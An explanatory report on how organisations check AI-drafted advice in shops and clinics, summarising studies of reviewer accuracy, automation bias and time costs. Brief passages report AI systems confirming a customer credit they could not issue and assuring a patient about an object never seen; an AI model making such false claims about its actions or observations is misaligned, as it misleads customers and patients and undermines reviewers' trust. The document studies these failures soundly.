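# Human Review and Automated Checks for AI Advice in Customer Service and Healthcare

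## What are advisory AI, human review and automated validation?

Advisory AI is software that drafts text, makes recommendations or answers questions, and it has its effect when someone relies on what it produces. Examples include the assistant in a shop's chat window that explains the returns policy and the system in a clinic that drafts replies to patients' messages for a doctor or nurse to send. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. Their answers read well and are often right, but some are wrong, so any organisation that uses them has to decide who or what checks an answer, and when. In human review, a person who knows the subject checks it. An automated check is software that tests an AI output and passes it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Automated validation means relying on such checks.

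Advisory AI systems vary in how much they are allowed to do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical systems into four levels. At the lowest, a system explains what an MRI scan is. At the middle levels, it extracts the medication list from a discharge note or gives a view on whether a scan suits a particular patient. At the top, it drafts the order for the scan and queues it for a clinician's signature. Customer-service systems often go further. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, that looks up records and follows a written procedure. It can issue a refund itself or hand the customer to a person, so its errors can include wrong payments as well as wrong statements.

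### A refund question and a swollen leg

In an invented example, a shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 two months ago, but nobody removed the old help page. A customer asks the shop's AI chat assistant whether she can return a coat she bought 40 days ago. The assistant looks up her order, searches the help documents and finds the old page. It replies that she is in time and will have her £90 back within a week of the coat's arrival. She posts the coat, and the returns desk refuses it. When she complains with a screenshot of the chat, the shop must either refund her or lose her as a customer.

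A check could have happened at several points. Before the reply was sent, an employee could have read it, or software could have compared the promised period with the current policy, while the customer waited. Later in the conversation, when she asked about postage, a supervisor could have stepped in and corrected the promise before she packed the coat. The next day, someone reading a sample of the chats could have written to her and deleted the old page so that the next customer got the right answer.

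In a hypothetical clinic, a patient writes through the portal, a secure messaging site attached to his medical record. His left calf has been swollen and sore since yesterday. He has been gardening and wonders if he has pulled a muscle. The AI drafts a friendly reply saying that a strain is likely and that he should rest, raise the leg, and get in touch if it is no better in a week. This is sensible advice for a strained calf, but the patient had a knee replacement five weeks ago, and the drafting system never received that part of his record.

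Pain and swelling in one leg are symptoms of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein. The NHS's *DVT (deep vein thrombosis)* page tells anyone who suspects one to ask for an urgent GP appointment or call the 111 helpline, because a clot can travel to the lungs and kill. Surgery raises the risk, and the clot can form weeks later. A nurse who opened the patient's record before sending the reply would have seen the operation. If the reply had gone out and the patient had written back that evening to say he was short of breath, a simple rule could have triggered escalation, the transfer of a case from the AI to a person. An audit the following week would also find the bad reply, but possibly too late to help him.

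### Where the person stands

In review before release, an expert reads and approves each output before it reaches the customer or patient, or before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a gate because the process yields no decision without her. She is still a gate if her sign-off has become pure routine and she reads nothing, because the definition only requires that the decision depend on her.

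Under supervision by exception, the AI handles cases itself, and a person steps in only when someone or something flags a case. Baum and Laux describe this person as a switch who can redirect a process that runs without her. They argue that the human's role changes in kind between steps five and six of a ten-step scale of automation that dates to the 1970s. At step five, the computer acts if the human approves. At step six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. In the shop, if the supervisor is at lunch, a reply that needs her approval waits, but a reply she can only veto goes out.

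Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the idea to management writers such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted an assistant to read every report and show the manager only the unusually good and unusually bad results. Software now does much of the assistant's work. Dekker and Woods, who were writing about air traffic control, also distinguish anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is something unusual in the process itself, such as a furious customer. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the situation is not handling it well, or soon won't be. A polite customer who is getting wrong answers therefore needs a supervisor, while a furious one who is getting correct answers may not.

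In a retrospective audit, an expert checks all outputs, or a sample, after they have taken effect. It is too late to stop those outputs, though staff may be able to repair the damage, and the audit mainly affects what the system does next. Baum and Laux do not count it as after-the-fact review when a batch of replies waits overnight for a reviewer who can still stop them. In pharmacy, AMCP's *Drug utilization review* (2009), from a US association of managed-care pharmacists, similarly distinguishes prospective, concurrent and retrospective review of medication.

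An organisation can combine these arrangements, and automated checks can run at any of the three points. At Keeta, an outside language model inspects conversations 24 hours a day.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time, choosing a probable next one given the text so far. It learns from its training text what is probable, so a false sentence can be as probable as a true one if it resembles that text as closely.

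Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the first stage of training, would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. A language model can be used to classify statements by counting as valid those it finds probable enough. If it must misclassify some statements, it must also generate wrong ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with a model that guesses.

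The date of a coat order and a patient's surgical history are facts of this kind, which follow no pattern. Developers therefore put the relevant records and rules in the model's input, along with the question. Jiang and colleagues describe a system that receives its business rules this way, so a new rule can take effect without retraining. The answer then depends on both the model and the material supplied, and either can introduce errors.

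Advisory AI can still invent facts. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for workplace AI, includes a support desk task in which a user asks the AI to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. None of the AI's tools can issue credits, so any reply that confirms the credit is false. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example from wound care, in which a model assured a patient "Yes, that is tape" about an object it had not seen.

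Omissions are harder to notice. The draft about the swollen leg, for example, omits the symptoms that would make the matter urgent. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) drew up 59 error codes for such drafts, including one for missing safety advice of this kind and another for failing to escalate a case to someone more senior or to more urgent care.

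The reply about the coat relied on an outdated policy and would have been correct three months earlier. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts misstating a policy as a violation, along with taking a forbidden action and failing to offer customers a benefit they are entitled to.

When context is missing, the system gives an answer that fits the information it received but not the actual person. The advice about the calf, for example, would suit a man who had not had an operation.

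### Errors in the text and errors in the record

A careful reader can find some mistakes using only the message and the reply. For example, a reply might promise 60 days in one line and 30 in the next, or recommend rest to a patient who has just reported chest pain. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a plan for a study of AI-written patient documents, has categories for contradictions between sections and for ambiguous wording, which a reader can also spot from the text alone.

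The replies about the coat and the leg are clear, courteous and consistent, so rereading them will not expose the fault in either. A reviewer needs the current returns policy to find the first fault and the patient's surgical history to find the second. Some researchers build this need for outside information into their definitions of error. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting false statements in clinical documents, checks each sentence against the individual patient's record instead of against general medical knowledge. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines both invention and omission by comparison with a reference text. Neither an expert reviewer nor a piece of software can apply such definitions without the relevant record or text.

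Sometimes the reference is not written down. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a developer must write a retailer's support policy from company records. Some of the documents disagree, and a few rules are known only to the simulated head of support. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a real hospital system, where staff had never documented some local workflows.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Access to the record removes one obstacle, but reviewers may still not open it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, makes them less likely to do so.

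### Four measures

In a hypothetical example, the shop's AI writes 1,000 replies, 50 of which are wrong. An automated check selects which replies a person sees before they are sent.

| | Check passes the reply | Check sends it to a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Wrong replies | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check or reviewer catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check flags as doubtful, here 95 out of 950, or 10 percent. Coverage, the share of cases the system completes without a person, is 86.5 percent. Residual error is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after every check and review. If the person corrects all 40 flagged errors, the 10 that the check missed leave a residual error of 1 percent. If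 she corrects only 30, the residual error is 2 percent.

In general, let e be the share of wrong outputs at the start, d the detection rate of the check, f its false alarm rate, and r the share of flagged errors that the person puts right. As long as she introduces no errors of her own:

coverage = 1 − ed − (1 − e)f

residual error = e(1 − dr)

Review before release is the limiting case in which the check sends every reply to a person, so d and f both equal 1. Coverage is then zero, and residual error depends only on the reviewer. The table also shows that under supervision by exception, about 70 percent of the replies sent to the reviewer are correct. This happens even with a fairly good check, because correct replies outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 before checking.

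Research on systems that may decline to answer uses coverage in much the same sense but often pairs it with another measure of error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) divides the wrong answers by the answers given, a ratio known as selective risk. In the table, that is 10 out of 865, or about 1.2 percent. The two error measures can differ greatly when coverage is low, so comparing systems requires checking the denominator. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes how a more selective system can lower its risk but answers fewer questions.

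### How the two sectors differ

These measures count every error equally, but ten missed errors in a clinic can do far more harm than ten in a shop. The shop can refund the £90 for the coat, though it loses some goodwill, while an untreated clot can kill the patient. The sector is only a rough guide to the stakes, because clinics also answer questions about parking, and a customer-service desk may belong to a bank, where errors can be serious.

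The shop tends to get feedback faster than the clinic. The customer finds out within days that the promise was false, and she complains. But the shop hears only about errors that hurt someone who notices them. If the AI had wrongly told her that she was too late, she might have kept the coat and said nothing. The clinic may take longer to find out that its reply was unsafe, and it may never find out if the patient goes to another hospital or his leg recovers by itself.

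Customer service and healthcare both handle many messages. Stanford Health Care's patient portal carried 246,588 message threads in the three months from which Chen and colleagues drew their data. A shop's customers expect an answer while the chat window is open, so a reviewer has only seconds or minutes. A portal message can usually wait some hours, although an urgent one, such as the message about the leg, should not.

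The sectors differ most in who can review the advice. A shop can train an employee to check refund answers against its policy, and may need a manager only for exceptions. The draft about the leg needs a clinician. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, describes clinicians as becoming the "final filter" for AI output, and for some decisions the law also requires a person. Even a clinician cannot assess the leg by reading alone. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, calls for a physical examination and a score. Major surgery within the past 12 weeks adds one point, tenderness along the deep veins adds another, and the clinician subtracts two if another diagnosis, such as a strain, is at least as likely. A score of two points makes a clot likely. The clinician cannot examine the leg through a patient portal, so the right correction is to replace the draft's advice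 with an urgent appointment.

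## How often do expert reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

In a 2025 simulation, primary care physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed about two-thirds of the errors in them. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes how Biro, Ratwani and their colleagues at MedStar Health and elsewhere gave 20 physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 messages from invented patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained an error. The physicians edited the drafts or left them unchanged before "sending" them.

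Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, much like the invented draft about the swollen leg. The last gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

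Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only five addressed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unedited, so for each error at least four others edited the draft but left the error in.

Afterwards, 95 percent of the physicians called the AI's drafts helpful, 80 percent said the drafts reduced mental workload, and 75 percent believed they were safe to use. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* also reports that 70 percent thought the drafts were accurate. Eighteen of the 20 physicians trusted the AI, although 19 had just sent at least one reply with an error in it. An organisation will therefore learn very little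 about whether its reviewing works by asking reviewers whether the drafts are safe.

If four in 18 drafts are wrong and reviewers correct about a third of them, about 15 percent of replies would still be wrong after a physician had approved them all. Real drafts may be wrong less often. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* summarises an earlier study in which 7 percent of replies drafted by the language model GPT-4 were unsafe if left unedited. If reviewers caught a third of those, nearly 5 percent of the replies sent would still be unsafe.

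The simulation was small and had only four errors, so the result for any one kind of error rests on one or two drafts. All the physicians worked with AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many mistakes they would have made writing replies themselves. They also had no history with these patients, whereas a patient's own family doctor might remember the knee operation without opening the record.

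### Why errors get past experts

Automation bias is the usual explanation for missed mistakes, and AHRQ notes that it is strongest under time pressure and high workload. Organisations tend to buy drafting tools for those conditions. A clinician who checks every draft as carefully as if she were writing it herself saves little time, so she has a reason to check less carefully.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The AI was fake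 and had a high error rate, so these numbers do not carry over to a working clinic, but they show that experienced readers are also misled by wrong suggestions, though less often.

Attention also declines when errors are rare. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters while a mock model drew boxes around its guesses. The more accurate the boxes became, the more often people accepted a box around the wrong letter. Those who had noticed that the model was poor searched the images thoroughly. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. For example, if an update halves a system's error rate from 10 to 5 percent, and its reviewers, seeing fewer errors, go from correcting 60 percent of them to correcting 20 percent, the error rate after review stays at 4 percent.

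Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare things the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that adding a second reviewer may not fix it, because people who work on the same stream of cases get used to the same low rate of errors and may well miss the same ones.

A draft also anchors the reviewer. Without one, the physician would have to work out for herself what was wrong with the child. If she reads a draft about stomach viruses first, she starts from that diagnosis and has to argue herself out of a plausible answer.

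Omissions are common in notes drafted by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. When Biro and Ratwani tested these scribes, they found 127 errors in 44 notes, and the most frequent type was leaving out something that had been discussed. The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors. Omissions are supposed to be the hardest to catch because, as the AI note-taking review *For the record* puts it, the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) observes that physicians in the message simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, provides slight evidence that omissions are harder to catch. The experts caught 51 percent of planted false positives,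 where the AI reported something that was not in the video, and 40 percent of planted false negatives, where it overlooked something. Omissions can't be the main explanation for the physicians' poor result, because most of them also missed a misspelled medicine that was on the screen.

### Trials of wrong advice

Several trials have since compared clinicians who received wrong advice with clinicians who did not. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. Despite their training, the physicians with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 30 percent of participants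 never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

Hard cases can lead a doctor and an AI to the same wrong diagnosis independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates this from copying by comparing doctors who could see the AI's suggestions with doctors who could not. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the software produced suggestions in all of them but displayed them only in some. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the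 software. Still, the comparison is a useful corrective to studies that count every shared error as automation bias.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and gave a final answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them (64.6 percent). Whether they kept it depended heavily on what they thought of the AI's citations.

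| | Physician judged that a citation supported the AI | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row has few cases, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so wrong answers with convincing sources may belong to harder questions. The pattern is still worrying because many products offer citations as a way for readers to check answers, and a source that seems to support a wrong answer may persuade an expert to accept it. Overall, the AI led the physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

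The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw only the diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis 25 to 31 percent of the time, and those who also saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30 percent of the time. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, the figure was 63 to 80 percent, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. However, the experiment had only 20 cases, and GPT-4 got between four and seven of them wrong depending on the format, so a couple of unusually convincing errors could explain much of the difference.

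Across these trials, clinicians followed wrong advice between a quarter and four-fifths of the time. However, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that people agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones, and that experts were harder to mislead.

### Where reviewers do better

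Some reviewers catch far more errors. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. I suspect this isn't due to the sample, because a clinician who checks a note of her own consultation already knows what was said, while a physician who checks a draft reply has to look up the information needed to verify it.

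In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of the medical AI system AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of its responses. The researchers concluded that cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually identify such hallucinations, and that cardiologists and AMIE together make fewer errors. But because the cardiologists reported the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5 percent would exclude any they missed.

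The same mechanisms apply outside medicine. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44 percent of planted errors overall, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. They often gave a planted error a low mark for agreement but left their own rating unchanged, so noticing an error did not always lead them to correct it. People who compared pairs of faces in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* also did much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong, although mistakes had no consequences for them and they may have tried less hard than they would at work.

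A support desk should expect the same of its staff. The employee who approves refund replies sees mostly correct ones and has a customer waiting, conditions that encourage both automation bias and fading attention. Her advantage over the physician is that her reference is often a single page. If the software shows the current returns policy beside the draft, she can compare 60 days with 30 in a few seconds.

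### Review in name only

Unlike these reviewers, doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, were rejecting claims in bulk without opening the patients' files, ProPublica reported in March 2023. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. The system they used, PXDX, is more than a decade old and does not write text. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, ProPublica reported more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

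Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Two Cigna health plan members later sued, arguing that the company had failed to conduct the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist.

If the reported figures are right, the doctor was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no denial went out without a signature. But she must have caught almost none of the mistakes, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. An organisation could check its own logs for this problem by comparing the time between opening a draft and approving it with the time it takes to read one.

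### Is a clinician in the loop a weak safeguard?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. According to an article in BMJ Future Health (2026), this recommendation rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. The simulation and the trials support this criticism, as does a less noticed result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. Clinicians who worked with an AI scored 82 to 85 percent on written cases, against 75 percent with conventional resources. But the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so any improvement they made to its answers was too small to measure.

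That comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, because a written case gives both them and the AI all the relevant facts. The patient with the swollen leg was in danger because the AI lacked a fact that a person could have looked up. An experiment that supplies all the facts in advance cannot measure how much a person helps by finding missing ones.

Defenders of review also say that it makes someone responsible, in addition to catching errors. The junior doctors in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* expected to review, edit and approve every AI-written note personally, and a doctor who expects to answer for a note has a reason to read it. But being responsible doesn't give her more time, and if her workload makes real checking impossible, signing the note mostly just makes her the person to blame for its errors.

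Review also produces corrections, which developers can use to learn what their system gets wrong. Researchers have begun to study these corrections directly, for example in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. Corrections are good evidence of the errors that reviewers notice, but they give no information about the errors that reviewers miss. In the message simulation, seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so a developer who treated unedited drafts as good ones would have counted the missed ketoacidosis as a success several times.

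The case for clinician review therefore depends on what else protects the patient. Danielle Bitterman, a researcher on the Mass General Brigham study, called human review "an essential safety step" but not "a single solution", which seems about right. A reviewer who catches a third of dangerous replies is worth having, but her review doesn't justify releasing a system that would be unsafe without it.

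### Can better design make reviewers more careful?

One proposal is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The face-matching researchers cite preliminary evidence that this reduces overreliance. Everett and colleagues tested the order in their trial, in which 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did about 9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This was partly because the AI anchored on the clinician's answer when the clinician went first. In the cases the researchers sampled, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first, and 3 percent when the AI did. Anyone who has reviewers answer first should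 therefore keep their answers from the AI, because a second opinion is worth little if the system giving it has read the first.

The trial is still a poor test of whether answering first protects people from bad advice, because the advice was mostly good. Chanda and colleagues offer better but discouraging evidence. Their physicians all wrote down an answer first, yet abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. Answering first also uses up much of the time that a draft is supposed to save.

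Showing reviewers the AI's explanations has had mixed results. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above the group without AI. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no reasoning, so the gain does not seem to have come from catching errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing the AI's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which adding explanations to a biased AI did not significantly change clinicians' scores (61.7 percent without explanations and 63.9 percent with them).

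Marking doubtful answers has the best direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Some physicians also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each answer, averaged across three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. It also does not show what happens when the light is green and the answer is wrong, though the citation results suggest that physicians would then be easier to mislead than with no light.

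Biro and Ratwani propose a simpler approach, highlighting critical text such as medicine names so that doctors verify it. That might have exposed the typo, but it could not have helped with the ketoacidosis because the draft never mentioned it.

A plain warning that the AI can be wrong is easy to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, such a warning reduced the influence of a biased AI, but the participants were not experts and the medical task was simulated. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial were misled even after completing a course on AI, so a one-line warning on a reviewer's screen probably won't help much.

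The argument for limiting each reviewer's workload is more indirect. AHRQ says time pressure makes automation bias worse, so reviewing fewer drafts per hour should reduce it. A limit would at least prevent approvals at the pace reported at Cigna, but it would not address the loss of attention that comes from seeing one correct draft after another.

Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue is meant to counter the tendency to miss mistakes when they seem rare. The organisation tells the reviewer afterwards which ones she missed, and removes any she approves before they can reach a customer or patient. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* explains that feedback on cases with known answers can change how common errors seem to a reviewer, even when the true rate stays the same. Planting errors is also the most practical way to measure a detection rate, since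 an organisation cannot count the real errors that everyone missed. If reviewers catch a third of errors, a test with 100 planted ones will give an estimate within about nine percentage points of the true rate 19 times out of 20.

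## What does reviewing every output cost in working time?

A reviewer spends time on every draft, including the correct ones, and spends more on those she has to rewrite. Suppose that answering a message without AI takes a time T. Checking a draft takes r·T, and a share q of the drafts needs rewriting, which takes a further w·T each time. As a fraction of T, the average time per reply is then

time ratio = r + qw

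The speed-up is 1 divided by this ratio. It is greatest, at 1/r, when no draft needs rewriting. For example, if checking takes half as long as writing, even perfect drafts can only double the number of replies a person sends in an hour.

In a hypothetical clinic, a nurse needs 300 seconds to answer a message herself, 120 seconds to check an AI draft and another 240 seconds to rewrite a bad one. As fractions of the time she needs to answer it herself, checking (r) is 0.4 and rewriting (w) is 0.8. If 40 percent of the drafts need rewriting, a reply takes 120 + 0.4 × 240 = 216 seconds on average, which is 28 percent less than without the AI. If 80 percent need rewriting, the average is 312 seconds, which is longer than answering without the AI. She breaks even when (1 − r)/w, or 75 percent, of the drafts need rewriting. Even if none do, she still spends 120 seconds checking each one, so she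 can work at most 2.5 times as fast as she would without the AI.

*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on tasks from paid professional work, makes a similar calculation by adding the time the model takes, the time an expert takes to assess the result, and the time a person needs to do the task by hand when the result isn't good enough. Assessing one result took an expert 109 minutes on average and cost about $86. The model's speed is therefore a poor guide to how much time an organisation will save.

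### Timing doctors as they edit

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, measured most of the formula's inputs. Nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital group answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by the language model GPT-4o, and a third told the software what to change in the draft.

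Doctors took 52.0 seconds on average to write an answer, and 27.9 to check a draft and edit it if needed. But they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly, and those 34 took 50.2 seconds each on average, about as long as writing from scratch. Nearly all of the saving came from the drafts they left alone, which must have taken about 21 seconds each on average. Assuming that a draft takes as long to check whether or not the doctor changes it, r is 0.4, q is 0.24 and w is a little under 0.6.

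Some of those untouched drafts contained advice the doctor disagreed with. One surgeon said he "edited only where there was strong disagreement". He left unchanged a draft telling patients to wait one week before washing their hair, although he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". A low q can therefore reflect lenient reviewing as well as good drafts.

Other doctors in the study, who did not know which method had produced each answer, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch. The answers written from scratch averaged about 90 characters, compared with 335 for the edited drafts. Writing an answer as full as the drafts would presumably have taken a doctor more than 52 seconds, so the comparison may understate how much time the AI saved.

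Giving the software instructions worked less well. Doctors changed 51 of the 144 drafts this way, using 2.6 instructions per draft, and each changed draft took 85.3 seconds. Across both methods, doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. One correction was to a draft that told patients no needle goes into the eye during surgery, although surgeons use needles for some steps.

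Time saved by letting errors through may be lost later in correcting them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates how much correction time would cancel the savings, using an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 percent got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0 percent were right. Per task, the AI saved 11.5 minutes and caused 0.245 extra errors, or 47 minutes saved for each extra error. The AI was therefore worth using only if someone could find and undo each extra error in less time than that. Staff can often correct a wrong refund in 47 minutes, but no amount of staff time can make up for a missed blood clot.

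### Drafts for patients' messages

Clinics that tried AI drafts on real messages saved much less time than the eye surgeons did. In an early pilot at Stanford Health Care in July and August 2023, GPT-4 drafted replies for 162 clinicians. When a draft was available, the clinicians started from it about 20 percent of the time. The average time per reply was 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could be due to chance.

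*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a later study in New York, covered ten months and more than 55,000 messages. The 75 healthcare professionals in the study used 19.4 percent of the drafts offered to them. Changes to the model's instructions had raised the figure from 12 to 20 percent. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, or about 7 percent less with a draft. The clinicians chose which drafts to use and may have used them mostly for easy messages, so the drafts may not have caused the whole difference.

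The software also drafted replies to every message, although 80 percent of messages received no reply. Suppose clinicians receive 500 messages, answer 100 of them and use the draft for about 19, saving 24 seconds each time, or just under eight minutes in total. If they also spend one second glancing at each of the other 481 drafts, they lose all the time they saved. The researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages where they are likely to help.

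Clinicians can use AI drafts much more often and still save no time. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study in a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians started from the draft for 58 percent of messages. They wrote faster when they used it but took longer to read before acting, and their total inbox time stayed about the same.

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, 2025) describes a pilot at Ohio State University that went worse. Six primary care physicians volunteered to help improve the drafts, and two left early. The other four voted unanimously against adopting the tool, because reviewing and editing its drafts added to their mental effort and existing software could do much the same job. Two physicians then assessed 201 of the later drafts. They would have used 56.5 percent of the replies to general messages, but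 about 45 percent of those needed major edits. Roughly 69 percent of the general drafts were therefore unusable or needed major edits, and the share for clerical messages was about the same. With the checking and rewriting times used for the nurse, she would save only 14 seconds out of 300 if q were 69 percent.

### How much of a draft would a clinician keep?

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to measure how much clinicians would edit drafts without asking them to edit any. The researchers, most of them at Dartmouth College, presented the work at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They extracted 146,000 conversations, each consisting of a patient's message and a clinician's reply, from 610,000 messages in the patient portal of a rural US health system. The conversations came from 10,105 patients.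 The researchers used almost all of them for training and ran their tests on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

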